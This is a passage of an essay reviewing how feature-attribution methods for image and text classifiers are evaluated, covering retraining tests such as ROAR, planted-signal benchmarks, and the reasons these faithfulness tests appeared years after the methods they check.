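| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

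F-Fidelity was never worse than the alternatives, though its result for LayerCAM was weak. In three of the five rows, removing a random part of the highlighted region alone produced a perfect order, so fine-tuning added nothing. On the text classifiers, the plain deletion test usually did about as well as F-Fidelity, apparently because those models are robust to missing words.

In the ROAR column, Grad-CAM maps scored better with added noise, even though noise breaks up their compact regions. This does not fit a simple preference for smooth masks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to mask leakage and possibly to problems in training. If leakage is the cause, shape affects ROAR in two opposing ways. Removing a compact region takes away more of the photograph's information, but the region's outline may give the new network more information about the class. Which effect is larger probably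 depends on the photographs and on the method.

The check also doesn't show whether F-Fidelity is biased towards smooth maps. Noise makes a map both less faithful and more scattered, so a test that rewarded only smoothness could still rank the noisy versions correctly. Blurring the maps would be a harder test, because it makes them smoother without adding information. The team also reports that Grad-CAM scores higher than the plain gradient under F-Fidelity on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They regard this as correct because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused, but a test biased towards smooth maps would give the same result.

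The evidence for both new methods comes from the teams that developed them. Junghoon Seo worked on both GOAR and the study of blurring, so those two are not independent of each other. Outside researchers have tested ROAD for this problem and found that smoothing improved its scores much as it improved ROAR's.

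## Why these tests came late

The delay before testing varied by method. For each of six methods, the table lists its date and, from the studies discussed above, the earliest retraining test and the earliest test with a signal planted in photographs. Lesser-known papers may contain earlier tests, so the true gaps could be shorter.

| Method | Proposed | Retraining test | Signal planted in photographs |
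|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2013 | 2018 | 2019 |
| LIME | 2016 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | 2018 | 2017 |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | 2018 | 2017 |
| Grad-CAM | 2017 | 2023 | 2019 |
| SHAP | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |

The tests came late for the gradient, the oldest method, but not for every method. ROAR came five years after the gradient, and a planted-signal test came six years after it. Song and colleagues also credit the gradient to a 2010 paper by Baehrens and others, which would add three years to both figures. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the gap is at most a year.

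### The case that they were not late

For the first few years, hardly anyone was working on the subject. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers on explainable AI, the wider field that includes feature attribution, from twelve major computer science conferences. It found five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, steady growth from 2016, and a sharp rise in 2018, the year ROAR appeared. The early figures may be too low because authors did not yet use terms such as "interpretability". Still, a five-year gap is less surprising if the field had almost no researchers for three of those years.

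Both ideas had also been used earlier. Researchers retrained models to select genes in 2002, and planted artificial features in the data for the 2003 competition, the LIME paper and the 2017 decoy digits experiment. But none of this work compared several attribution methods on a large image classifier.

Few researchers took up the ideas, either. Nauta and colleagues list the evaluation methods used in 361 papers from 2014 to 2020. By their lists, 18 papers compared explanations with a known answer built into synthetic data, 31 removed or added features step by step, and 62 compared explanations with what a knowledgeable person would expect. More than three times as many papers checked explanations against human expectations as against a planted answer, though the groups overlap and the 361 papers include kinds of explanation that these tests don't suit. The main question is why so few researchers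 used the tests, more than why nobody thought of them.

### No answer key

Hooker and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as the first difficulty in judging an attribution method. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still states that no ground truth exists for what a correct explanation should be. This is broadly true for an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs.

The belief that attributions have no ground truth to check against is a weak explanation for the delay, because it also led people to build tests. Hooker and colleagues designed a test that needs no ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues call the ground truth for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined", so they made artificial pictures.

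The belief may have mattered more indirectly, because anyone who wanted correct attributions to compare against had to construct them, which can be laborious. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of Shapley values. Checking them against the version that uses the model's expected output requires knowing how the missing features are distributed for every combination of known ones. With 20 features there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and few datasets contain enough examples of each. The benchmark avoids this problem by generating data from a known distribution, which makes it possible to compute the correct values exactly.

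A constructed answer key is also open to dispute. *XAI-Units* uses hand-built models and calculates the correct scores relative to a baseline input, because most attribution methods use one. This choice is reasonable, but the plain gradient has no baseline, so it can give the correct slope of a function and still not match the key.

### Convincing pictures

Several researchers blamed the habit of trusting examples. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos wrote in 2020, as Nauta and colleagues report, that researchers too often assume an explanation is faithful, and that unverified intuition can mislead. They asked for falsifiable hypotheses about explanations. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) complain that researchers often "proclaim interpretability axiomatically without evaluation". In a large experiment, they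 compared attributions with placebo explanations, a control similar in purpose to ROAR's random ranking. The attributions improved people's decisions only marginally, and sometimes made them worse.

Surveys confirm that many papers supported their explanation methods only with examples. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a method, 33% gave only examples, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a user study. The share relying on examples alone fell over the period reviewed. In an earlier review, which Nauta and colleagues cite, Nunes and Jannach found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. The two reviews selected papers differently, so the improvement between them may be smaller than it looks.

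Quantitative evaluations did not necessarily test faithfulness. In 73 of the 312 papers, researchers measured exactly one property, often whether the explanation agreed with prior knowledge or beliefs, which is a measure of whether a map looks sensible.

Other authors saw no need to test, some arguing that their models were interpretable by design. Zachary Lipton had already pointed out in 2016 that even a transparent model can be too large for a person to follow.

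These figures don't explain why researchers relied on pictures. They may have found pictures convincing, or they may have had nothing better. The first reason seems likely to have played a part, since a map that traces the edges of an object looks right whether or not the network used those edges. Researchers who couldn't see a failure would have had little reason to test for one. This is an inference, but it fits the effect of the 2018 randomization experiments, which made the problem visible by showing that some maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized.

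### Axioms and computing costs

The inventors of integrated gradients turned to axioms because they could not think of a suitable experiment. Nauta and colleagues found other papers that offered mathematical theory instead of measurements.

The preference for axioms has lasted. Sarpong and Commey use axioms as their "primary tool of comparison" because a theorem about a method holds for every dataset and benchmark. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct. Their survey includes 26 papers that characterise methods by axioms and 20 that evaluate methods, although they chose papers for their roles in the argument and did not try to count all the papers in the field.

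Axioms probably satisfied some authors and reviewers, but they can't account for most of the delay. If they did, the methods with the most theory behind them should have had the longest gaps before testing. In the table, integrated gradients was tested both ways within about a year, while the gradient, which came with no such set of axioms, had the longest gap before a planted-signal test.

The demand for computation is better documented. Hooker and colleagues write that retraining is the most computationally demanding part of ROAR, and that their experiment was already too large to include more methods. They chose ResNet-50 partly because it could be trained to nearly the best accuracy of the time in a reasonable period. One reviewer accepted the computational demands as the reason for testing so few methods.

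The amount of computation required explains the scale of the early tests better than it explains when they appeared. It explains why nobody ran some 2,700 trainings in 2013, but not the absence of smaller tests. At the speed Rong and colleagues later reported for ROAR on CIFAR-10, testing eight methods would take about nine hours. Computers were slower in 2013, but networks for handwritten digits were small. Planted-signal tests need even less computation, because one trained network can be used to test every attribution method.

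### What an explanation is for

Faithfulness tests are useful only to people who want faithful explanations, and researchers were unclear about their aims. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim addressed this confusion by distinguishing three ways to evaluate explanations: testing them with experts on a real task, testing them with ordinary people on a simplified task, and scoring them by calculation, without people. They considered the last kind, which includes tests like ROAR, most suitable after user studies had shown that the explanations were interpretable.

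The reviews of the ROAR paper by Hooker and colleagues show the same disagreement. One reviewer cited Doshi-Velez and Kim and objected that a person has to interpret an explanation at some point for it to count as interpretable. The reviewer thought human studies might supply the philosophical foundation the field lacked.

Researchers still have not settled the definitions. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), a review in ACM Computing Surveys, finds no standard meaning for basic terms such as faithfulness, completeness and stability, and concludes that this hinders benchmarking. *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of 362 publications, sorts their evaluation measures into 41 groups and reports a lack of consensus.

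Researchers rarely tested explanations on people either, though uncertainty about aims could have led them to do that instead of testing on networks. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found evidence from a human evaluation in 0.7% of papers. This is far below the 22% in Nauta and colleagues' review, partly because they counted only papers that introduced methods at major conferences, a much narrower literature. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model is still largely untested.

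Of the proposed explanations, unclear aims fit the dates best. The 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim appeared in the same year as the caption experiment and a year before ROAR, and Been Kim worked on all three. She also worked on the randomization tests and the later planted-signal studies described above. Her interest in evaluation could account for both the clearer aims and the tests, so this overlap does not prove that one led to the other. It suggests that the timing depended heavily on a few people deciding that evaluation was a research problem in its own right.

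### Feature selection and statistics

Researchers in feature selection had used retraining and deliberately useless features for 15 years before ROAR. Poor contact between that field and feature attribution may explain the delay, but this is an inference, since none of the people who built the later tests gave that reason. Some evidence comes from ROAR's acceptance note, which included a suggestion to mention recursive feature elimination. This implies that the submitted version had not made the connection clear. There was a similar delay with suppressor variables. In 2014, Haufe proposed a method that gives them no credit, and the benchmark built around them appeared in 2021.

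Closer contact might have produced the tests sooner, but would not have solved their main problem. In feature selection, it makes no difference which of two identical features a person keeps, because either one gives the same predictions. But an attribution method has to report which of them the model used. Retraining, which was borrowed from feature selection, also treats identical features as interchangeable, as the example with a copied feature showed.

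### Negative results

One review of ROAR suggests that negative results are hard to publish. The reviewer wrote that the paper's significance was "severely hampered by the negative results", and would change the score only if the authors improved the method enough to show its practical value.

The rest of the review makes the remark look more reasonable. The reviewer complained that ROAR gave most methods similar scores with no explanation, so the test itself might be at fault. A suspicion about coarse maps also proved largely right. The reviewer raised the rating after discussion but still had concerns. Another reviewer disagreed with the main criticism, arguing that one test need not separate every method from every other.

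NeurIPS accepted the paper. A year earlier it had published the randomization tests, on which guided backpropagation did poorly, and in 2020 it published the debugging tests. Negative results could evidently be published at a leading conference, but these cases don't show how many similar papers were rejected or never written.

Incentives may have mattered more before submission. Researchers who propose a new attribution method can choose which tests to run, and it is risky to choose one where a random ranking might score better than their method. Such choices could slow the spread of a test even if no one suppressed a negative result. This too is an inference, and it is hard to check because researchers seldom report which tests they decided against.

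### Present use

There seems to be no count of how many attribution papers from 2025 and 2026 use retraining or planted signals. As a rough guide, Song and colleagues cite eleven papers that used ROAR to compare attribution methods: one from 2019, four from 2020, four from 2021, one from 2022 and one from 2025. They chose these as examples and first released their study in 2023, so the list probably understates recent use. It shows that ROAR spread quickly after publication, but not whether its use has declined since.

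People who apply attribution methods test them less often than the people who invent them do. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) examined 187 papers that applied explainable AI. Of these, 152 (81%) included no evaluation of the explanations, and 92 of those 152 used SHAP.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, do use retraining. Their method changes the path along which integrated gradients averages the gradient. It splits the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns, $x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where a larger $\sigma_i$ means a more prominent pattern. The path is then

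$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\, \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ does, starting with those for the prominent patterns. The rough outline of the image therefore emerges from the baseline before the fine detail. This order is meant to keep noisy gradients out of the result.

They ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, where their method lowered accuracy the most. With half the pixels removed, the retrained network was right about 30% of the time. On ImageNet and two collections of pet and flower photographs, they used insertion and deletion tests instead, with three networks each. They also used ROAD, the version without retraining, and checked whether the maps located labelled objects. They did not report a test with a planted signal.

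Their main score subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet it is $0.380 - 0.038 = 0.342$, compared with 0.159 for ordinary integrated gradients. They argue that subtraction cancels the bias from altering the images. This is doubtful, because Picard and colleagues measured a much worse distribution shift for insertion than for deletion, so the two biases need not be equal. Some of the reported advantage may also come from the new maps being less speckled than the old ones, since smoothing alone can improve both ROAR and ROAD scores.

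Before proposing a way to sharpen Grad-CAM-style maps, Domeniconi and colleagues used artificial pictures with planted shapes to decide which evaluation measure to trust. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and checked how closely each measure's scores correlated with the similarity between the maps and the planted shapes. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted region, had the lowest correlation. It also gave good scores to a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two.

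The measure that did best was their own, ARCC, which combines three others:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the map stays similar when the network is given only what the map highlights, and complexity is the share of the picture highlighted. One bad term pulls the whole score down. If the three terms are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, ARCC is about 0.25, while their ordinary average is 0.63. The team then used ARCC to evaluate the new maps on other images. This is sensible, since a planted signal needs a specially trained network and ARCC doesn't. But the conclusion depends on whether a measure that works for small shapes on busy backgrounds also works for ordinary photographs.

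New tests with known answers are still appearing. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds its answer key by changing parts of the input and recording the effect on the prediction. Many attribution methods estimate importance in much the same way, so such a key may favour them.

Of the language model papers discussed above, the 2025 study of actors' names used a planted shortcut, while *Jacobian Scopes* and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* used altered prompts. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would take far more compute than the ROAR experiments did, but planting a signal in a small amount of fine-tuning data would not.
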